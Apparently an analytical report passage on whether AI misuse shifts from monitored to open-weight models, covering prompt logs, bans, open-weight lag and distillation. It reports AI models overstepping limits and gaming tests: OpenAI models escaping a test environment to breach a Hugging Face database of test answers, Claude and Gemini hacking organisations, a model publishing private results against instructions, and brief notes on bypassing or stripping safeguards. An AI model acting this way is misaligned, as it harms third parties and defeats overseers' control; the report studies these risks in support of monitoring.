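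Mentions of WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar chatbots made for criminals fell by 8.7%. Someone breached WormGPT earlier in the year and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users. People who leave a monitored provider can end up trusting criminals with this kind of data, and that risk may keep some people on commercial models.

### Prompt logs from attackers' computers

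Prompt logs, unlike forum posts, record what people asked a model to do. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a large collection of logs from the computers of attackers who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Cisco's Talos intelligence group published findings from the logs in August 2026. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the files by accident, and most had used closed models.

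Closed models predominate partly because of how Talos collected the logs. Talos was studying the traces that cloud-based AI leaves behind, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini are closed-model companies' own products. The collection also over-represents careless people, because attackers who delete old files or chose a local model for secrecy are less likely to be in it.

Most of the attackers got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. In one case, a user gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. This is direct evidence of leakage, but a single case can't show how often it happens. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who was running attacks that flood websites with traffic, but only after that person had built the tools.

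If safeguards rarely stop anyone, they give few people a reason to leave. The small amount of switching in Biasini's account is therefore poor evidence that stronger safeguards would also cause little switching. Stronger safeguards would block more people, some of whom would look for another model.

Biasini also found that novices could produce malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and that they struggled to improve them. Experienced attackers used the same kind of AI tools to build complex software. They are also more likely to be able to run a model without a provider.

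### Investigations across companies

Google can combine records from its own AI service with evidence from victims. The 16 November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. It describes a growing move from simple prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together with little supervision. The May edition drew on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's business for investigating cyberattacks.

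Google's third-quarter edition gives an idea of how fast such systems work. A financially motivated group built and launched a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours, CyberInsider reports. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes another case, in which an intruder set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud account and then tried to obtain more chips. If an intruder ran a downloaded model on such machines, the victim would have a cloud bill and an investigator might find the files.

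Mandiant can study only the attacks that victims notice and ask it to investigate. Even then, the evidence may not show which model the attacker used. If an attacker writes a phishing email with a model downloaded to a laptop, the victim has no record of how the attacker wrote it. The sample also favours attacks on organisations that can pay for an investigation. Google's reports cover more than a single AI provider's logs, but they can't establish what share of attacks use open-weight models.

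### Movement, growth and better detection

The evidence fits growth in both monitored and unmonitored channels better than a general move from one to the other. Forum members discuss open-weight models much more than they did in February, but they also discuss jailbreaks more. The known switches are individual cases, and several of the people involved kept using commercial models too. Better detection may account for some of the rise in serious cases at Anthropic, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

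A fall in detected misuse would be even harder to interpret. In a hypothetical case, a provider detects 5,000 harmful requests one year and 3,000 the next.

| What happened | Harmful requests to the provider | Share it detects | Requests it detects | Harmful requests elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Movement | 6,000 | 50% | 3,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
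| Growth in both channels | 12,000 | 25% | 3,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Better detection | 4,000 | 75% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |

If 4,000 requests move elsewhere, the total stays the same. If misuse grows in both channels while users get better at hiding it, the total rises by a third, but the provider still detects fewer requests. In the last row, a better detector records fewer requests because it lets the provider ban users sooner. Suppose 500 users each sent 20 harmful requests in the first year before the provider banned them. If it now bans them after eight, they send only 4,000, and a detector that catches three quarters of those will record fewer than before. Total misuse across both channels falls by 40%.

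A provider could rule out some of these explanations with its own records. It could run the same classifier over the stored requests from both years and check how many harmful requests users typically send before a ban. Neither check would find someone who had moved to a downloaded model. For that, researchers need evidence from outside the company, such as scans for model servers left open to the internet.

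### Defenders who switch models

Some of the people who leave after a refusal are trying to stop an attack, like the Hugging Face investigators who switched to open-weight models in July 2026. The refusal delayed their response to the break-in, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Evidence from a break-in can contain real attack code, so a filter that checks only the content may not reliably distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

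Cases like this also distort misuse figures. A provider whose classifier mistakes an investigation for an attack may add the blocked requests to its count of harmful traffic. When the investigators leave, the count falls and the safeguard appears to have worked. Anyone who measured the rise in open-weight use could also mistake the investigation for misuse that had moved.

Talos calls the delay a "safety penalty" and argues that attackers meanwhile can freely use unrestricted models. But most of the attackers in its own prompt logs used commercial models, which usually did what they asked. This suggests that Hugging Face was at a disadvantage because safeguards blocked its honest request while other people got malicious ones through, not necessarily because its attackers had less restricted models.

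More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued for open-weight models in a public letter that same month. They acknowledged that open weights carry risks but urged policymakers not to ban them, partly because defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both positions can be right, since an open-weight model that helps an investigator may also help an attacker whom no provider can block.

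A provider can reduce the problem by checking who its users are. Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic programme that lets verified security professionals continue work that its safeguards might otherwise block. This could keep many defenders on a monitored model if they are verified before an attack begins. A small organisation that applies during a break-in may not be able to wait for approval, so keeping an open-weight model ready would still be sensible.

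The same difficulty arises in biology. In two cases involving venoms and toxins, Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because similar research can produce painkillers as well as poisons. A stricter filter would have hindered these researchers but also driven away people developing medicines. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

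### The cost and intelligence value of bans

A ban can make misuse slower and more expensive even when banned users come back. One man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection. Others paid resellers, who might cheat them. Anthropic also stopped several influence campaigns before they found a real audience. One had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, most of which drew little visible response. It might have failed even without a ban.

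In a passage on attackers seeking paid AI access, the National CIO Review's article reports that prices for stolen credentials more than doubled in 2026. If this applies to AI accounts, it suggests that many criminals still prefer commercial models to models they can download for free. Bans could have raised the price by making working accounts scarcer, but so could growing demand. Criminals also don't bear the full cost of using commercial models, because the owner of a stolen key may have to pay for the requests.

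Losing access may do little to slow determined groups. The chikungunya platform was back within days, and when Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, lost one pool of accounts, it quickly switched to another. Limits on who can use a model seem to have held better in at least one case. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Its attempts included attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, and all of them failed to get it access to the model.

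The other argument for bans is that the investigations behind them help protect people elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's investigators work out what a user was doing and, where possible, who they were, and that the team then uses the findings to strengthen its defences. Organisations also shared information about the influence campaigns. OpenAI's tip exposed the Kenyan operation, and one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

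Some of the most useful information came from banned users who returned. When the chikungunya group came back after its ban, Anthropic learned that the group's research was still advancing and went beyond a grant proposal. By contrast, the missile developers in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude when Anthropic banned them, so they could continue some of their work where Anthropic could no longer see it.

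## Company disclosures: use inside AI developers and under private contracts

Misuse that moves off a company's platform may still turn up on a forum or in a victim's network. AI use by a company's own staff rarely leaves such traces, so the public learns its scale mostly from figures the companies choose to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI published several in 2026, and all of them point to rapid growth.

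### How much AI the developers use themselves

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to a company paper described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This share doesn't show how much AI the company uses. If Anthropic's engineers still write as much code by hand as they once did, an 80% share means the company now merges five times as much code. If the total hasn't changed, they have handed four fifths of the writing to Claude.

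In September Anthropic reported a broader figure, saying that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The label covers work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model that overrates Claude's part would inflate the share. The company also reports about 30,000 agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) running at once on its main internal platform, though some may be doing very little at any given moment.

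According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Each of the heaviest tenth of users went through more than $7,000 a day. "Researcher" here includes people who build research infrastructure or manage projects. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person working an eight-hour day. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

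An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, because more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced. Even so, researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other channel where they now ask those questions.

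Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's spending chart as nearly flat at $150 to $165 a day from June into July, then climbing to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If Astra cost more per token than the model they used before, some of the increase reflects its price rather than extra use.

According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Without the starting figure, readers can't tell whether coding now takes a tenth of a per cent of OpenAI's computing power or most of it.

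### An outside check on Anthropic's figures

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. On a simple reading, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

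Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In March, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, according to gentic.news. By October, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips or a colleague's decision.

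METR also identified several models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The acceleration in progress is clear only when the internal models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anyone who judges a developer by its products will therefore tend to underestimate the models its staff are using.

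METR's conclusions are independent, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and took out most of what METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He argued, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That risk is real, but the argument also serves Anthropic's interest in keeping its methods secret.

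### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, escaped the test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held the test answers. Limits on customers could not have prevented this, because the public could use GPT-5.6 Sol only with guardrails and had no access to the other model.

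Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Even a company that owns the computers and keeps complete logs may not read those logs in time. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay based on public documents, argues that developers leave much of their internal use unmonitored. It asks developers to at least log all internal use, search the logs for signs of deception and follow up on what they find. It adds that as models improve, companies will probably need systems that can intervene while a model is working.

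KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar accidents at other companies. Anthropic went back through 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Anthropic found the attacks by searching old records, which is a good argument for keeping records. Google's delay is a reason not to assume that every incident has been published. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

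The attacks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google happened during tests, not while staff were using AI for everyday coding. Limits on internal use may not prevent such attacks. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, allows safety testing from the start, so it alone would not have stopped a model from escaping during a test.

### Whether limits on release cause internal use

In 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that AI companies would keep more of their best systems to themselves and might never sell some of them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market. The leading company would gain the most, because its system would help build the next one, and it would have a reason to hide its progress from rivals. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally.

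Stix and colleagues argue that a company withholds a model because internal use is so valuable. With leakage, the company would instead use a model more internally because something prevented it from selling the model. If they are right, a legal delay on releases might add little internal use, since the company would have wanted the model for its own staff anyway. A delay could still add some, because it would free chips and leave the company needing another way to recover its training costs.

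Claude Mythos Preview fits the first explanation better. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Its researchers had already reported large gains from the model in the March poll, so the limit on release can't have started the internal use. The limit may have increased that use if some of the chips that customers would have needed went to staff instead. Testing this would require knowing how Anthropic divided its chips between customers and staff before and after it decided to limit the release.

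The same is true of Anthropic's pause on releases, announced on 30 November. METR had already described staff using unreleased models, one of which had finished training in July. More generally, internal use grew rapidly at both companies while they were selling new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had recently updated Mythos and Fable. Most of the growth is therefore probably independent of any limit on release. The steady release of new products also suggests that the retreat from the market that Stix and colleagues predicted had not gone far by then, even though the companies kept their strongest models internal for months.

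OpenAI stopped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, and customers kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra. One concern was that the new model did things it had no permission to do. Withholding the model from customers doesn't by itself stop staff from using it, and this behavior is at least as worrying inside the company, where the model may have access to research code and other models.

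### Pauses that reached internal work

Companies have also restricted their own use. OpenAI withdrew one unreleased model after it posted its test results publicly despite an instruction to keep them private. According to Transformer, the company improved the safeguards and then put the model back into internal use. No law required this, and one OpenAI employee said it had slowed the company's own work. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

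The table compares larger restrictions with the limit on Mythos Preview.

| Measure | Release to customers | Training | Use by the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations only | No pause announced with it | Already under way |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | No general halt | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Coding agents stayed in use |
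| OpenAI, from 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra not yet on sale | Astra work only in more secure environments | Computing moved to other models |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Paused for the most capable models | Paused for the most capable models when they use tools |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | New advanced models paused | Next model delayed by at least six weeks | Full internal use of one model postponed |

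After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down the system it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. Researchers' spending on coding agents rose steeply during those weeks, so total internal use may well have grown during the pause. The pause didn't necessarily cause the rise, and if Willison is right, access to a new model did.

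On 7 August OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it required staff to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures are the closest that any AI company has come to publishing a leakage rate. They imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2%.

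OpenAI could see both kinds of work, so the 85% is not leakage to an unobserved channel. The restrictions were a response to what Astra could do, and the same chips may be much less dangerous when running a weaker model, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of the risk remained. It also covers a single week with no comparison group, and some of the increase in other work might have happened anyway. Still, OpenAI had heard from researchers who found other uses for the chips, and it expects the same to happen whenever it introduces new controls. A government that paused one class of model would probably see a similar shift, and couldn't assume that AI research as a whole had slowed by the same amount.

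OpenAI went further in late September, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a Press Trust of India report. Inference means running a trained model. Coding agents use tools constantly, so on a literal reading OpenAI's staff could no longer give much of their daily coding to its strongest models, though they could presumably still use weaker ones.

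Anthropic's November measures also covered part of its internal work. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company postponed the *full* internal deployment of a frontier model, so it is unclear how many staff had access in the meantime. Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

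Anthropic moved staff as well as delaying the model. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mainly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI's August figures show how easily a company can switch chips to other work, but someone has to set up that work. A pause that also takes people off capability research should therefore lead to less substitution than one that only takes away their access to a model.

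### Zero retention and the 30-day rule

How much a developer can see under a private contract depends on where the model runs and what the contract lets the developer keep.

| Arrangement | Content the developer sees | Volume it sees | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Passes through its systems, but it stores almost none | Yes | Refuse at the time; close the account |
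| Customer-run installation | None, unless the customer shares it | Only if the software reports it | Refuse to renew or update |
| Encrypted processing | None, or only a filter's verdict | Usually | Cut off access |
| Classified government use | Depends on clearance and contract | Depends on contract | Enforce the contract, if it learns of a breach |

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider can still run filters on a request when it arrives and refuse it. It may be able to keep a filter's result without keeping the text. But it can't compare requests from different days, so the missile developers in Yemen would have been much harder to recognise under such a contract.

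Anthropic's requirement that data from its most capable models, including Fable 5, be stored for at least 30 days restores its ability to review past use, but some customers may leave as a result. Suppose 1,000 businesses have zero-retention contracts when the rule takes effect. 800 accept it, 150 move to a weaker Claude model that the rule doesn't cover, and 50 install an open-weight model on their own servers. Anthropic can then review past use by the 800 that accepted, but it can no longer even refuse requests from the 50 that now run their own model.

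People with something to hide have more reason to leave than other users do. If ten of the 1,000 are misusing the model and they behave like everyone else, about eight will stay under the new rule, and the trade would look good. If six of the ten instead install their own model, Anthropic gains records on the four who stay and can no longer refuse the six who left. The rule would then reduce harm only if what Anthropic learns about the four prevents more harm than refusing the six used to. Some of the six would also get less help, because the model they moved to is weaker.

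The chikungunya platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partner services with zero data retention, which shows why a provider might accept this risk. For regulated firms that object to storage, one possible compromise is that the customer keeps the records and lets the provider's classifier search them. Anthropic's staff would then see text only after the classifier had found a suspicious pattern. The customer would have to be unable to delete or alter the records, because otherwise the people most worth checking could remove the evidence.

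### Models outside the developer's reach

A customer may instead run the model in its own data centre. The developer knows who the customer is and what it paid, which is more than it knows about someone who downloads an open-weight model. It may also receive a count of requests if the software is connected to the internet. If the installation is offline, the developer learns how the model is used only when the customer reports it or allows an inspection. The model's refusals remain in place as long as the customer can't retrain it.

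Encrypted processing can keep the content from the developer even when the model runs on someone else's servers. The usual method uses chips that decrypt the request only inside a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. The chip can also certify which software is running there, which makes a compromise possible. A safety filter can run inside the protected area and send out only its verdict. The developer could then count refusals and cut off a customer with too many, but would struggle to tell an attack from a false alarm. Without such a filter, the developer sees little more than the amount of computing used.

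In classified work, a government may run the model on a network that has no connection to the developer. The developer's employees can't see the requests without a security clearance, and may not know what kind of task the model performs. The contract can let cleared employees see some of the use, but the government decides how much. The developer's rules on use may still formally apply, but only people who work for the government or hold its clearance can notice a breach. A government inspector could check the logs, which could make the government's own limits work quite well. Enforcing the developer's limits would depend on the inspector telling the company about a breach, which secrecy rules might forbid.

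## Capability tests and estimates: how soon open-weight models catch up

A customer who runs a closed model on an isolated network still has to get the model from its developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. The *open-weight lag*, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one, limits how much restrictions on closed models can achieve. If the lag is six months, withholding a dangerous capability from customers keeps it out of open-weight models for about six months, unless the restriction itself changes the lag.

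### A dated example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June, about 19 weeks later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave both models 70 short hacking tasks and found that they did about equally well, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

If Anthropic had blocked every malicious cyber request to Opus 4.6 from the first day, attackers who needed help with tasks like these would have had to wait until mid-June, when they could have used GLM-5.2. A block that started on 1 April would have delayed them by only 11 weeks, because GLM-5.2 would still have been available in mid-June.

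The block would have remained effective longer for harder work. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. In July, an attacker who wanted a model to carry out a whole intrusion would still have been worse off without Opus 4.6. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and the networks had no active defenders.

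A permanent limit on closed models remains somewhat useful after open-weight models catch up, because each new closed model can put them behind again. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did not match them in June. The limit always covers the last few months of progress, so it is most useful just after a large jump.

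AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but a model that is months behind is already good enough for some attacks. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Estimates from three months to nine

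Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index and uses it to measure open-weight models' lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint American and British test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, discusses how new restrictions might change the gap.

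| Models | Ability measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, average over time | General | About 7 | Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI |
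| Kimi K3 | Cyber | About 6 | CFR |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, late November | General | Up to 9 | Tom's Hardware |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they count from the release of different closed models. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). The lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5 and five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch counts only from the release of a closed model that is *significantly* better, which shortens the lag further. If Epoch required an open model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching, its estimate of the average lag would rise from four months to six. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro by counting from the release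 of GPT-5, the model it most resembled.

The choice of test matters at least as much. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind. CAISI found that V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on a well-known set of mathematics problems (97% to 92%) but lower on a programming test that CAISI has never published (44% to 60%). Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, and a private test shows how much of the improvement carries over. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, which may serve them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

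GLM-5.2's estimated lag depends on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. On AISI's simulated networks, it was nearly seven months behind.

Epoch's seven-month estimate of the lag covers Chinese models, not all of which are open-weight. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally long before releasing them. Those extra months matter for a limit on internal use, but the release date is the better starting point for a limit on customers, because outsiders could not have misused the model before then.

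The nine-month figure is a projection. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month gap and expects it to widen if Chinese developers find it harder to rent chips and copy American models. It also cites the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and the Chinese models did poorly on some of the new tests.

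All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Someone deciding whether to withhold a capability needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two figures are equal only if both sides keep their pace. AISI found lags in cyber of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, so a developer who relied on the earlier figure could have expected open-weight models to take several months longer to catch up than they did.

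Four to seven months seems a fair range for how long open-weight models take to catch up in cyber capabilities, because estimates from separate evaluators using different tests mostly fall within it. There is much less reason to apply this range to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

The lag is also longer for people without access to servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. Someone who can rent hardware doesn't have to wait that long or pay much. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

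### How long safeguards on open models last

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but this adds very little to the lag. In a test by the Financial Times, removing the safeguards from open models took less than ten minutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding from AISI that safeguards can be removed within minutes.

Often an attacker has no refusals to remove. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a web browser engine. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and an attacker would not need to state one either. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

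In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models and many more than American ones. CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed, so the results show the least help a user could expect.

### Distillation as a route out of the observed channel

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can transfer a capability from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding by AI agents. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in June Anthropic told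 two US senators about another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, which it linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba campaign.

That is more than nine times the February figure, but it doesn't show that distillation grew ninefold. The February count covers three companies, while the September count covers only one. The September total may also include the exchanges from June, and Anthropic may have become better at recognising such exchanges.

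Distillation is common and often legitimate. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes the Chinese campaigns as a breach of the American companies' terms of service. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique and criticises American companies for treating it as theft. The lag depends on how much the copying developer learns, whether or not the distillation is permitted.

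### How much of the lead copying recovers

The number of exchanges does not show how much a copying developer learns from them. War on the Rocks warns that working out how much of China's progress comes from distillation alone would be complex. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made an estimate, which ChinaTalk explains. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI abilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation closes half of that lead, or 6.5 months, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model.

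A sixteenfold difference is four doublings, so the first step makes each doubling of computing power worth 3.25 months, if all doublings count equally. The result is sensitive to the ratio. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses a tenfold difference, which converts to a lead of just under 11 months. If the true lead is 7 months, copying and all other Chinese advantages together would have to account for only about 4 months, or about 2 with ChinaTalk's extra two months for unreleased models.

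The assumption that distillation recovers half the lead is harder to check. DeepSeek had full access to R1 when it ran those experiments, whereas a company that copies Claude gets only what Anthropic lets customers see. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch observes, but the same lag could arise if distillation recovered three months and other methods recovered the rest. ChinaTalk mentions several such methods, including stolen secrets and training data that becomes much cheaper a few months after American companies first buy it.

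The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag points to copying, since each Chinese release follows an American one by a few months. This is weak evidence, because the lag would be just as steady without copying if American companies always had 16 times the computing power and both sides grew at the same rate.

Copying also takes time. Epoch points out that even a company that understood a new closed model immediately would have to train its own, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently have a lot left to work out themselves.

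Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The lower figure is close to IFP's 13 months. By IFP's conversion, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times the computing power that the Chinese companies have, unless AI sped up American research. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

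### Whether a delay could make leakage negative

If other developers depend on copying, a limit that leaves them less to copy could also delay open-weight models. Unobserved use would then fall along with observed use, so the leakage rate would be negative and the limit would pass the break-even test no matter how harmful unobserved use was. This follows from ChinaTalk's argument, described earlier, that holding American models back for six months would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of material.

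In the earlier example, suppose Anthropic had held Opus 4.6 back for six months, until 5 August. The outcome depends on how much of that delay would have carried over to GLM-5.2. (The example does not assume that Z.ai actually copied Opus 4.6.)

| Part of the delay that carries over | GLM-5.2 appears | Compared with the release of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 June | 7 weeks earlier |
| Half | Mid-September | 6 weeks later |
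| All | Mid-December | 19 weeks later |

If the delay doesn't push back the unmonitored release at all, attackers get the capability on the same day as before, and the public gets an unmonitored version seven weeks before the monitored one. If it pushes back the unmonitored release by the full six months, everyone outside Anthropic waits another six months for the capability, and the gap between the two releases stays the same.

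IFP's figures also imply a limit to the effect. If Chinese developers would reach a capability on their own after 13 months, and now reach it after 6.5, withholding a model can delay them by at most another 6.5 months. Even if Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 to itself for two years, open models would still have caught up by about March 2027.

Only limits that reduce what a rival can learn have this effect. Refusing malicious requests more effectively would not, because a company that wants to improve its own model mostly needs answers to ordinary requests. The Chinese campaigns asked Claude for help with software engineering, which a misuse filter is meant to allow.

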